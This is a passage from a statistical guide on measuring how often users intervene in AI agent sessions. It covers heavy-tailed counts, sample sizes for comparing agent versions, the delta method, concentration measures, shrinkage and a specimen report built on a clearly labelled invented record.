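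The slope of the line can also be badly wrong. For simulated data with a true index of 1.5, straight lines fitted to histograms gave indices between 0.2 and 0.5, which would imply an infinite mean. One reason is that many bins far out in the tail are empty. The fit leaves them out because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and the remaining bins make the tail look heavier than it is. The calculated standard errors did not reflect this error. Fits to the cumulative distribution gave closer indices, from 1.4 to 1.6, but their standard errors were also misleading.

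### Capping, trimming and logarithms

Analysts often reduce the influence of extreme values by changing the data before averaging. Capping replaces every value above a limit with the limit, while trimming removes the largest values. A third option is to average the logarithms and convert the result back, which gives the geometric mean.

Each of these estimates something other than the mean. The table applies them to the Pareto example of minutes per intervention and to a new release that doubles the length of only the longest 1% of interventions.

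| Summary | Original release | New release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.65 | +22% |
| Mean, capped at 60 minutes | 2.74 | 2.92 | +6% |
| Mean without the longest 1% | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 1.95 | 1.96 | +0.7% |
| Median | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0% |

The new release takes the team 22% more time, but the trimmed mean and the median don't change. Trimming 1% of interventions discards 22% of the time spent. In a real log, the discarded interventions might be the cases where an agent damaged a database and someone spent the afternoon restoring it. Pan and colleagues want benchmarks to report tails and severity instead of means, which is impossible once an analyst has discarded the extremes.

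The altered averages are still useful for some purposes. With a cap of 60 minutes, the standard deviation is 4.5 minutes, so 1,000 interventions give a standard error of 0.14 minutes and the usual formula works reasonably well. The capped mean measures how long interventions take on average if time beyond the first hour doesn't count. The geometric mean describes a typical intervention, but multiplying it by the number of interventions underestimates the total. For 1,000 interventions, the result is 1,950 minutes, while the expected total is 3,000.

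Logarithms are also undefined for sessions with no interventions. Adding 1 to every value avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the unit. Adding one minute to a ten-second repair changes it far more than adding one second does.

Capping makes the most sense when the extreme values measure something irrelevant. *TraceLab* measures a session from its first event to its last, so a session left open over a weekend can last for days. Limiting each wait for the user to one hour lowers the mean session from 8.2 hours to 1.8, and the mean falls similarly in later figures on SyFI TraceLab, from 7.5 hours to 1.7. The researchers chose a one-hour cap because agent services keep a conversation's earlier text ready for reuse for only a limited time. After capping, the top 1% of sessions in the original figures still account for at least 15% of the total time.

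The choice of limit can matter a lot. When Baumann and colleagues calculated session time per line of code, they excluded idle periods longer than two minutes. In *TraceLab*, the median wait for a user is 1.4 minutes and the 90th percentile is 20.6 minutes, so the same rule would remove more than a tenth of the waits. Some of those would be lunch breaks, but during others the user would be carefully reading the agent's work. A developer who picks the limit before looking at the results, for a reason such as the length of a shift, can't adjust it to make an agent look better.

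## Comparing two agents when interventions cluster

A developer wants to know whether a new version of an agent reduces interventions by 20%. The obvious experiment is to give some users the old version and others the new one, then compare the two groups' intervention rates. If users differ as much as those in the invented record, this takes nearly 2,000 users. If each user tries both versions instead, fewer than 100 can be enough, though this design introduces other problems.

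### Sample size for a 20% reduction

Let μ₁ be the expected number of interventions per user with the old version and μ₂ the expected number with the new one. The number of users needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [log(μ₂/μ₁)]² × [(1/μ₁ + α) + (1/μ₂ + α)]

Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, derive this formula, and Chen and colleagues use it to plan asthma trials. It has three ingredients:

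- **1.96 + 0.84:** a two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, 80% of estimates will pass it. This percentage is the test's power.
- **log(μ₂/μ₁):** this is the logarithm of the rate ratio the developer wants to detect. For a 20% reduction it is log(0.8), or −0.223. Because it is squared, detecting a 10% reduction takes more than four times as many users.
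- **1/μ + α:** dividing this by n gives the variance of the logarithm of a group's mean. The negative binomial variance of one user's count is μ + αμ². A small change in a mean changes its logarithm by that amount divided by μ, so the variance has to be divided by μ².

The first two ingredients give 2.80²/0.223², or about 157.6. In the invented record, users average 10 interventions over ten sessions, so a 20% reduction would bring them to 8. Under the Poisson model, α is zero:

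157.6 × (1/10 + 1/8) = 35.5, or 36 users per group

With the moment estimate of α, 2.97, the answer is very different:

157.6 × (1/10 + 1/8 + 2 × 2.97) = 972 users per group

If the developer recruited only 36 users per group, the experiment would have about an 8% chance of detecting a true 20% reduction. With Poisson standard errors, the developer would find a significant difference about 70% of the time even if the two versions were identical.

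Recording more sessions per user hardly helps, because it shrinks 1/μ and leaves α alone.

| Sessions per user | 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ | 2α | Users per group | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 5.94 | 1,291 | 1,291 |
| 10 | 0.225 | 5.94 | 972 | 9,720 |
| 100 | 0.0225 | 5.94 | 940 | 94,000 |

A developer who pays for each session should therefore prefer many users with one session each. Cundill and Alexander's main example has almost the same α. They plan a trial of a vaccine against hookworm, which doctors measure by counting eggs in stool samples. To detect a 30% reduction from an average of 71.4 eggs with 90% power, the trial needs 505 people per group. The Poisson terms alone would imply three people per group, less than 1% of that total.

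The planners of LASER, a trial of an air-filtering device for severe asthma, made this mistake when they used a Poisson model to calculate a minimum of 222 patients. *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma* recalculates the figure with a negative binomial model and gets 524 patients for a "shape parameter" of 0.8 and 600 for 1.0. The parameter estimated from the trial's data was 0.94. The required sample rises with this parameter, so it must be α here, not 1/α.

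### Planning with an uncertain α

The formula requires a value of α before the experiment starts, and the twenty users don't provide a reliable one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.50 gives 509 users per group, about half as many as the moment estimate gives. Published results may not help either. *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) notes that medical papers rarely report the dispersion parameter, and the published studies of coding and web agents don't report it.

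Chen and colleagues show how much this matters. They planned a one-year asthma trial to detect a halving of the attack rate with 80% power, using their estimates from 62 earlier trials. They compared three ways of choosing the sample size:

| Method | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Use the median predictions of the attack rate and α | 105 |
| Make the power average 80% over all plausible values | 210 |
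| Reach 80% power in 90% of plausible scenarios | 585 |

Part of the increase comes from uncertainty about the attack rate. With the rate fixed at its median, raising α from 0.60 to 2.83, the ends of its 95% interval, raises the requirement from about 75 patients per group to about 150. But that interval is for a typical trial, and α varies more across individual trials. One standard deviation of this variation multiplies or divides α by about 3.4.

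Small pilots can be particularly misleading. When Chen and colleagues used only the 14 trials of severe asthma, they estimated α at 0.03, which gave a sample size of 41 patients per group. When they used a model that shared information on α across all 62 trials, the estimate rose to 1.59 and the sample size to 88 per group. A developer who estimates α from a dozen early users could easily underestimate it too, and recruit too few people.

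One remedy is to update the plan during the experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest re-estimating the event rate and α from early results without looking at which patients received which treatment. A developer could do this after the first hundred users and recruit more if intervention counts vary more than expected. Not knowing which version each user has prevents the developer from stopping when the new one happens to be ahead.

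### Giving each user both versions

Suppose each user works with both versions, and a coin flip decides which comes first. In the negative binomial model, a user with multiplier v is expected to intervene vμ₁ times with the old version and vμ₂ times with the new one. The ratio of the new count to the old is μ₂/μ₁, whatever v is. A user who intervenes six times as often as average does so with both versions, so this habit no longer affects the comparison.

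Both α terms then drop out of the formula. If each user does ten sessions with each version, 36 users in total are enough.

Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, reach a similar result without assuming a particular distribution. If ρ is the correlation between a person's results in the two periods, the paired design needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a design with separate groups. The division by 2 arises because each person tries both versions, and the factor 1 − ρ arises because stable differences between people cancel. In the invented record, ρ is about 0.97 for totals over ten sessions, so the paired design needs roughly 30 users (1,944 × 0.03/2) instead of 1,944.

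Tasks can be paired too. Miller recommends comparing language models on the same questions, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. In his example, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Agents can attempt the same task twice from a clean start, but a person who supervises both attempts will remember what went wrong in the first. In a paired experiment, each user should therefore get different tasks with each version, assigned at random.

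### Learning, carry-over and uneven reactions

Users may get better at working with agents during the experiment. Randomising the order of the two versions keeps this from biasing the comparison. Suppose the new version reduces interventions from 10 to 8 per ten sessions, and practice removes one more in the second period, whichever version users have then. Users who start with the old version go from 10 to 7, a difference of 3. Those who start with the new one go from 8 to 9, a difference of 1. The average difference is 2, which is the new version's true effect.

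The analyst has to average within each order and then average the two results. If 15 of 20 users started with the old version, a simple average over users would be 2.5, because it would include some of the effect of practice as well as the effect of the new version.

Carry-over, in which the first version changes how people behave with the second, is harder to deal with. If the new version teaches users to write clearer requests and they keep the habit, they may intervene 9 times rather than 10 when they switch to the old one. Leaving practice aside, users who start with the new version then show a difference of 1 (8 against 9), while the others still show 2. The average is 1.5, which understates the improvement. Carry-over can also overstate it. Users accustomed to a better agent may lose patience with the old one and intervene 11 times, which raises the average to 2.5.

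Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first can wear off, but Shi and Ye point out that this does little to undo habits. In their example, an HIV prevention trial, young women used a monthly vaginal ring and daily pills in random order. Women who had grown used to the ring might find the pills burdensome and take them less reliably. Shi and Ye also warn against testing for carry-over first and discarding the second period only if the test is significant, because the test has low power and the two-step procedure can produce too many false positives.

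Users may also react differently to the new version. It might halve one person's interventions and leave another's unchanged, and these differences don't cancel. Suppose the individual rate ratios have a standard deviation equal to half their mean and are unrelated to how often people intervene. This adds 0.5² × (1 + α), or 0.99, to the variance term. The factor is 1 + α because heavy users account for so many of the interventions that their reactions dominate the total. The experiment then needs 192 users instead of 36, still about a tenth of the number needed with separate groups.

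A paired design can also fail because of who takes part and which tasks they submit. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked 57 open-source developers to list tasks in advance and then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The group concluded that selection effects were severe enough that it needed to change the design. If people hold back the tasks they would hate to do without AI, randomising the rest can't show what would have happened on the missing ones. The same could happen with two versions of an agent if users save their important work for the one they trust.

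### Randomising users or sessions

The developer could also flip a coin before every session, which would give each user a mix of versions, though not necessarily an even one. The table compares the designs for users with ten sessions each, assuming steady rates, no carry-over and the same 20% reduction for everyone.

| Design | Users needed in total |
|---|---|
| Each user gets one version | 1,944 |
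| A coin flip for each session, all sessions pooled | 259 |
| A coin flip for each session, compared within users | 79 |
| Five sessions with each version, compared within users | 71 |

Randomising sessions needs far fewer users than randomising users because each heavy user's interventions are divided between the versions. Pooling the sessions loses some of this advantage, since a heavy user may by chance get seven sessions with one version and three with the other.

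Randomising by session is a poor choice if one session affects the next. If one version of a coding agent leaves a project in a mess, the next version has to deal with it, and some of the resulting interventions are counted against the wrong version. Frequent switching may also confuse users. Longer blocks, such as a week with each version, reduce both problems but leave more time for a user's work to change between versions.

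When developers randomise by user, they often still measure results by session, a mismatch that *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes as common in online experiments. The analysis then has to treat each user as a cluster.

### Interventions per turn

A rate per turn adds a complication, because the number of turns and the number of interventions both vary with the sample of users. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) describes how Microsoft handles such ratios in its online experiments.

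The delta method approximates a complicated function by a straight line near the estimate, then calculates the variance of the line. The step from the variance of a mean to the variance of its logarithm, in the sample-size formula, was one example. For a ratio, let Sᵢ be user i's interventions, Nᵢ the user's turns and R the overall rate, ΣSᵢ/ΣNᵢ. With K users and an average of N̄ turns each:

variance of R ≈ [var(S) − 2R × cov(S, N) + R² × var(N)] / (K × N̄²)

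The expression in square brackets is the variance of Sᵢ − R × Nᵢ, the difference between a user's interventions and the number expected from their turns. We can illustrate this by inventing a number of turns for each of the twenty users.

| Users | Interventions each | Turns each | Expected at 0.1 per turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 300 | 30 | +30 |
| 6 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 75 | 7.5 | −5.5 |
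| 4 | 1 | 50 | 5 | −4 |

There are 200 interventions in 2,000 turns, so R is 0.1. The squared differences add up to 2,106, and the standard error is:

√(20/19 × 2,106) / 2,000 = 0.024

The Poisson formula gives a standard error of only 0.007. Treating each user's number of turns as fixed gives 0.039, which is too large here because users with more interventions also have more turns, and dividing by turns partly adjusts for this. If turns varied a lot but interventions didn't, ignoring the variation in turns would make the standard error too small.

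Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on simulated data with 1,000 clusters of very different sizes. The true standard error was 0.0090, and the delta method gave 0.0091, while treating observations as independent gave 0.0052. A random-effects model also gave an accurate standard error, but it estimated the average as 0.547 when the true value was 0.667. It gave small and large clusters nearly equal weight, so it was estimating the average across clusters instead of the average across observations.

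With two groups of users, the developer divides each group's standard error by its rate to get the standard error of the log rate, then squares these two values, adds them and takes the square root. For two groups like the one in the table, this gives √(0.235² + 0.235²), or 0.33, so the experiment could reliably detect only a reduction of about 60% or more.

The new version may also change the number of turns. If it stops more often to ask questions, the same work takes more turns, and interventions per turn fall even if people step in the same number of times. Comparing turns per user in the two groups will show whether this has happened, in which case interventions per completed task may be the better measure.

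### False improvements from a few users

An unchanged agent can look better because a few heavy users are away. Suppose one of the two heaviest users in the invented record goes on holiday and everyone else behaves as before. The mean falls from 1.00 intervention per session to 140/190, or 0.74. This looks like a 26% improvement, more than the developer was hoping for, and a Poisson test comparing the two periods gives a p-value of 0.006. If both heavy users are away, the mean falls to 80/180, or 0.44.

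Random assignment doesn't prevent this in a small experiment. If the developer randomly splits the twenty users into two groups of ten, there is a 47% chance that both heavy users land in the same group. That group would average about 1.56 interventions per session and the other about 0.44, even if the agents were identical. To avoid this, the developer can rank users by their past intervention rates, pair neighbours in the ranking, and randomly give one member of each pair the new version.

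The length of the test also affects who is in it. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors. In the paper's model, doubling the length of a test only halves the resulting bias. In a simulated two-week test, the bias exaggerated the effect by about 7%, and a correction based on leaving out each day in turn removed nearly all of it. The paper defines heavy users by how often they visit, but frequent users of an agent may also intervene at a different rate.

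The simplest check is to recalculate the comparison leaving out one user at a time. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, distinguish a cluster's leverage, which is its potential to change an estimate, from its influence, which is how much the estimate actually changes when the cluster is removed. For a plain average, a user's leverage is their share of the sessions. In the invented record, all twenty users have the same leverage, so the two heavy users stand out only by their influence.

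Leaving out one user at a time can still miss that a result depends on several users together. If both heavy users have the old version, the new one appears to reduce interventions by 71%. The reduction is still 58% without one of them, but it disappears without both. The developer should therefore also leave out the few most influential users together to see how much the result depends on them. The main estimate should still include the heavy users because their interventions are real.

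The other check is to compare each user's rates in the two periods. In the holiday example, the 19 remaining users have the same rates in both, so the apparent improvement disappears. This comparison leaves out people who appear in only one period. Deng and colleagues note that active users are more likely to appear in both, so the users it includes don't represent everyone. If a heavy user left because the new version was worse, the comparison would miss the experiment's most important result, so the developer also needs to find out why people left.

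## Reporting the distribution as well as the mean

Every report should include the mean, because readers can use it to calculate the total number of interventions. It should also show how interventions are spread over sessions and users, because a few heavy users can change the mean, and a reader who sees only the mean can't tell whether they have.

### Workloads and typical sessions

The invented record has a mean of 1.00 intervention per session, so a developer who expects 5,000 sessions with similar users should plan for about 5,000 interventions. Using a median would underestimate this total. The median user intervenes 0.2 times per session, which would give only 1,000 interventions, and the median session has no interventions, which would give zero.

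*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that translates programs from C to Rust. Across six programs, the user intervened 29 times, mostly by giving the agents written guidance, and each intervention took about 5 minutes. That is a mean of 4.8 interventions, or 24 minutes, per program, so fifty similar programs would take about 20 hours of the user's time. But the count ranged from 1 to 11, so the user may need anywhere from 5 minutes to almost an hour for the next program.

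The number of interventions avoided depends on the original mean as well as the percentage change. Over 1,000 sessions, the 4.2% reduction in *Wink* would mean 42 fewer interventions if the original mean were 1 per session and 420 fewer if it were 10.

Two agents can have the same mean number of interventions per session and still call for different decisions. Suppose each has 1,000 interventions across 1,000 sessions. Agent A has one in every session, while agent B has none in 950 sessions and 20 in each of the other 50.

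| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per session | 1 | 1 |
| Sessions with no intervention | 0% | 95% |
| Median | 1 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 20 |
| Share from the top 10% of sessions | 10% | 100% |

Nobody can leave agent A unattended, but one person could probably supervise several of its sessions at once. Its developer should look for a step that goes wrong every time. Agent B usually works without help, and its developer should find out what the 50 bad sessions have in common and how to stop them early.

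Real usage can be just as divided. In SWE-chat, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines of code on average, but most sessions were not evenly split. Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote more than 99% of the code in 41% of sessions and none of it in 25%, which leaves about a third of sessions in between.

### Quantiles, top shares and the Gini coefficient

The simplest addition to a mean is the share of sessions with no intervention. In the invented record, that share is about 62% if the intervention counts in each user's sessions follow a Poisson distribution, as assumed earlier.

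Quantiles describe the rest of the distribution. The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of observations don't exceed. On the same assumption, the 90th percentile of interventions per session is 3 and the 99th is 9, so one session in a hundred has about nine times the mean number of interventions or more.

Quantiles are less reliable when there are few observations. Among the twenty users, the 90th percentile lies between the 18th user, who has 10 interventions, and the 19th, who has 60. Three common ways of interpolating between them give 15, 35 and 55. For a group this small, it is clearer to list the counts or give the share of interventions from the top 10% of users. Here the top 10% is two people, who account for 60% of interventions.

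Top shares also depend on who happens to be in a small sample. The top 10% would have about 48% of the interventions if the twenty users included one heavy user instead of two, and about 23% if they included none.

Criminologists have worked on similar measures because a few streets have much of a city's crime. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, note that studies choose different cut-offs, such as the top 5% of streets in one and the top 10% in another, which makes them hard to compare. They recommend the Lorenz curve, which shows every cut-off at once. To draw it for the invented record, we rank users from the most interventions to the fewest and plot the cumulative share of interventions against the cumulative share of users:

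| Share of users, heaviest first | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 80% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% |

If all users had the same count, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area above the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone has the same count and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of 0.829 under the curve, and the area under the diagonal is 0.5:

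Gini = (0.829 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.66

With few users, the coefficient can't reach 1 even if one person makes every intervention. Multiplying by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of users, corrects this and gives 0.69. Bernasco and Steenbeek suggest estimating the standard error with the jackknife, which gives about 0.08 here.

Very different records can have the same Gini coefficient. If 66% of users never intervened and the rest intervened equally often, the coefficient would also be 0.66 before the correction, but the top 10% of users would have made only 29% of the interventions. A report should therefore also give a top share.

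### How much concentration chance produces

The claim that "a few sessions cause most interventions" can be another case of the Great Percentage Fallacy, so it needs a comparison with what chance alone would produce. Under a Poisson model with a mean of 0.5 interventions per session, 9% of sessions have two or more interventions, and these sessions account for 39% of all interventions. The top 10% of sessions account for 41%.

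The next table gives the same calculation for other means.

| Mean count per unit | Units with none | Share from the top 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 41% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 37% | 30% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0% | 16% | 0.18 |

Interventions in the invented record are far more concentrated than they would be by chance. Users average 10 interventions each, and the top 10% of users account for 60% of the total, compared with 16% expected by chance. Sessions average one intervention each, and the top 10% of sessions account for about 62%, compared with 30% expected by chance.

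Bernasco and Steenbeek propose an adjustment for data with fewer events than units. If 5 crimes occur in 10 places, at least five places must have none. The ordinary Gini coefficient is then 0.5 even when no place has more than one crime. Their version compares the data with the most even distribution possible. For c events in n units, when c is smaller than n:

adjusted Gini = 1 − (n/c) × (1 − Gini)

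In the example, this gives 1 − 2 × 0.5, or 0. Across 14,375 street segments in The Hague, the Gini coefficient before the adjustment was 0.86 for assaults and 0.73 for break-ins. Assaults seemed more concentrated because there were only 7,135 of them, fewer than one per segment, compared with 37,121 break-ins. The adjustment lowered the figure for assaults to 0.72 and left the one for break-ins unchanged.

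The adjustment doesn't remove the effect of chance, because random events aren't spread as evenly as possible. With a mean of 0.5 per unit, purely random events have an adjusted Gini of about 0.35. With a mean of 1, the adjustment changes nothing and the coefficient is still 0.52.

Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, compare crime data with random scatter. In one simulation, they assigned 1,000 crimes at random to 1,000 street segments, and 20% of the segments had half of the crimes. The crimes still looked concentrated after they dropped the segments without crime, as other researchers had suggested. Among the remaining segments, 12% had a quarter of the crimes, compared with 25% under an even spread. Chalfin and colleagues therefore measure how many fewer segments account for a given share of crime than would under random scatter.

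If every user in the invented record has the same intervention rate, about 38% of users should account for half the interventions. The two users with the most interventions, 10% of all users, account for more than half.

A developer can run this comparison on a real log by assigning the interventions to turns at random, repeating this many times and averaging the results. Assigning them to turns instead of sessions accounts for long sessions having more chances for an intervention. With this adjustment, a striking figure can look ordinary. For example, the longer sessions in *Programming by Chat* had most of the corrections, but they also had most of the messages.

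Another way to remove the effect of chance is to estimate how much the underlying rates differ. In *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues fit a negative binomial model to the counts and calculate the Lorenz curve of the gamma distribution that describes the underlying rates. That curve depends only on α. In a simulation with 1,000 places, the top 5% truly had 22% of the risk. The raw share of events in the top 5% started near 100% and approached 22% only after several thousand events, while the model-based estimate was close after a few hundred.

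The method assumes that events don't trigger one another. In a second simulation, each event triggered an average of 0.7 others in quick succession. With 2,500 events, the model-based estimate of the top 5% share was 52%, but the true share was still 22%. Removing events that were probably triggered by earlier ones lowered the estimate to 29%.

None of these measures shows whether the users who intervene most this month will also do so next month. Chalfin and colleagues discuss a method that ranks streets by one year's crime and then measures the top streets' share of the next year's crime. They object that it mixes concentration with persistence, since crime could be equally concentrated each year but on different streets. But a developer deciding which users to help needs to know about persistence. If all users had the same rate and exposure, the top 10% of users in March would make only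 about 10% of the interventions in April.

### Two different averages

"Average interventions per session" can mean total interventions divided by total sessions, or the mean of the users' individual rates. The first, called the pooled rate, weights every session equally, so a user with 100 sessions counts ten times as much as a user with ten. The second weights every user equally.

In the invented record both averages are 1.00, because every user has ten sessions. In the earlier variation with 100 sessions for one heavy user, the pooled rate was 2.55, but the average of users' own rates is still 1.00. The gap between the two depends on whether people who use the agent more also intervene more per session:

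pooled rate = mean of users' rates + cov(sessions, rate) / mean sessions per user

With one user at 100 sessions, the mean is 14.5 sessions per user and the covariance is 22.5, so the pooled rate is 1.00 + 22.5/14.5, or 2.55.

As with the quasi-Poisson and negative binomial estimates, the pooled rate is suited to forecasting total workload, and the average over users describes a randomly chosen user. The average over users is less sensitive to a single dominant source. If the pushback rate in Entire.io's repository were 20 percentage points higher, the pooled rate in SWE-chat would rise by about 3 points, but an average over all 707 repositories would rise by only 0.03 points. However, that average would count a repository with one session as much as one with almost 3,000.

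### Ranking and shrinking individual rates

Developers also want to know which users or tasks have the highest intervention rates. Ranking them by raw rate is misleading when some users have much less exposure than others. Wainer, in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, traces this mistake to ignorance of a result that Abraham de Moivre published in 1730. The standard deviation of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

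Suppose 1,000 users all have a true rate of 0.5 interventions per session. Half of them have had two sessions and the other half have had fifty. About nine or ten of the users with two sessions will have four or more interventions, a raw rate of at least 2.0. Almost nobody with fifty sessions will have a raw rate as high as 1.0. If users are ranked by raw rate, the top ten will therefore consist almost entirely of users with two sessions. The bottom of the ranking will too, because about 184 users with two sessions will have no interventions.

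Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each user's rate towards the average, and it pulls harder when there is less data. For counts, the calculation follows from the negative binomial model. Let m be the mean rate per session across users, with k = 1/α as before. Before seeing a user's record, we assume that their rate λ follows a gamma distribution with density proportional to:

λ^(k − 1) × e^(−kλ/m)

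If the user then intervenes N times in T sessions, the Poisson probability of that count is proportional to λ^N × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives:

λ^(N + k − 1) × e^(−(T + k/m)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, and its mean is the shrunken estimate:

estimated rate = (N + k) / (T + k/m)

The formula treats every user as if they had arrived with k interventions in k/m earlier sessions. These imaginary sessions strongly affect the result for a new user, but their influence becomes very small as the user's record grows. Statisticians call the method empirical Bayes when they estimate m and α from the other users' data instead of choosing them in advance.

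The next table uses the invented record's mean of 1.00 and its maximum-likelihood α of 1.50, which gives k = 0.67. The last two users are newcomers with one session each.

| Interventions | Sessions | Raw rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking. Suppose users average 0.5 interventions per session and α is 1. A user with 4 interventions in 2 sessions has a raw rate of 2.0, and a user with 75 in 50 sessions has a raw rate of 1.5. Their shrunken rates are 1.25 and 1.46, so the user with more sessions now ranks first.

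Shrinkage reduces error on average, but it can increase it for people who really are unusual. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) makes this point about agents' success rates, which it shrinks using a beta prior. Suppose an agent has tried a skill five times and the prior treats all success rates as equally likely. If the true success rate is 50%, shrinkage reduces the mean squared error from 0.050 to 0.026. If the true rate is 99%, shrinkage increases the error from 0.002 to 0.021.

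Estimates for individual users also need a minimum amount of data. *PEBS* (2026) models how people will rate a chatbot's answers and applies shrinkage to the adjustments for each person's rating habits. With five or more ratings per person, the shrunken adjustments predicted new ratings better than a single adjustment for everyone. Without shrinkage, individual adjustments needed 20 ratings per person to match the single adjustment. At around three ratings per person, the shrunken adjustments did worse than the single one, so the paper advises waiting for five.

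Even an accurate ranking of rates may not show where to direct effort. The CDC notes that Utah has the lowest rate of lung cancer of any US state, yet lung cancer kills more people there than any other cancer. Bernasco and Steenbeek accept that police usually need to know the number of crimes in a place, because that determines how many officers to send. A developer who wants to save the most human time should look first at the tasks with the most interventions in total, even if their rates are ordinary.

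### A specimen report

The table below reports on the invented record. The release number, dates and counting rule are also invented. The session figures depend on the Poisson assumption described above, though a real log would supply them directly. "Expected by chance" means the value if all users shared one Poisson rate.

| Item | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | User stops, corrects or takes over from the agent; repeated corrections of one mistake count once | |
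| System and period | Release 2.3, default permissions, 1–31 March | |
| Exposure | 200 supervised sessions, 2,000 turns | |
| Clusters | 20 users, 10 sessions each | |
| Pooled rate per session | 1.00 (standard error 0.39) | |
| 95% interval for users in general | 0.37 to 1.84, from resampling users | |
| Mean of users' own rates | 1.00 per session | |
| Sessions with no intervention | 62% | 37% |
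| Interventions per session | Median 0, 90th percentile 3, 99th percentile 9 | Median 1, 90th percentile 2, 99th percentile 4 |
| Interventions per user | Median 2, maximum 60 | Median 10 |
| Share from the top 10% of users | 60% | 16% |
| Gini coefficient across users | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Index of dispersion | 3.9 by session, 30.7 by user | 1 |
| Pooled rate without the two heaviest users | 0.44 | |

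Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of observations whenever a standard error allows for clustering. Here, this shows that the interval depends on 20 people, although there are 200 sessions. The table has a row for the system and period because Pan and colleagues argue that an incident rate describes a model together with a particular way of measuring it, so reports should record the version of both. If the log includes the time spent on each intervention, the report should also give the total and the upper quantiles, without trimming the longest cases.

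Some of these rows could reveal what individuals did. Baumann and colleagues removed names, email addresses and passwords from SWE-chat before releasing it, but removing names doesn't protect people in a group of twenty, because coworkers can often guess who the heaviest users are. The top 10% is two people with 120 interventions between them, so either could subtract their own 60 and learn the other's count.

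Health agencies face the same problem with rare diseases. *Kidney Cancer Data*, from Iowa's health department (Iowa HHS), withholds some figures based on small numbers and combines five years of cases to withhold fewer. A developer can also combine several months or merge small groups. A public version of the specimen could say that eight users made 180 interventions and the other twelve made 20. It should leave out the maximum and the rate calculated without the two heaviest users, because readers could use them to work out the missing counts. The index of dispersion also needs care because two users' counts account for most of it.

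These limits matter much less for a large company. With 10,000 users, the top 10% would be 1,000 people, and their combined share of interventions would reveal almost nothing about any one of them.
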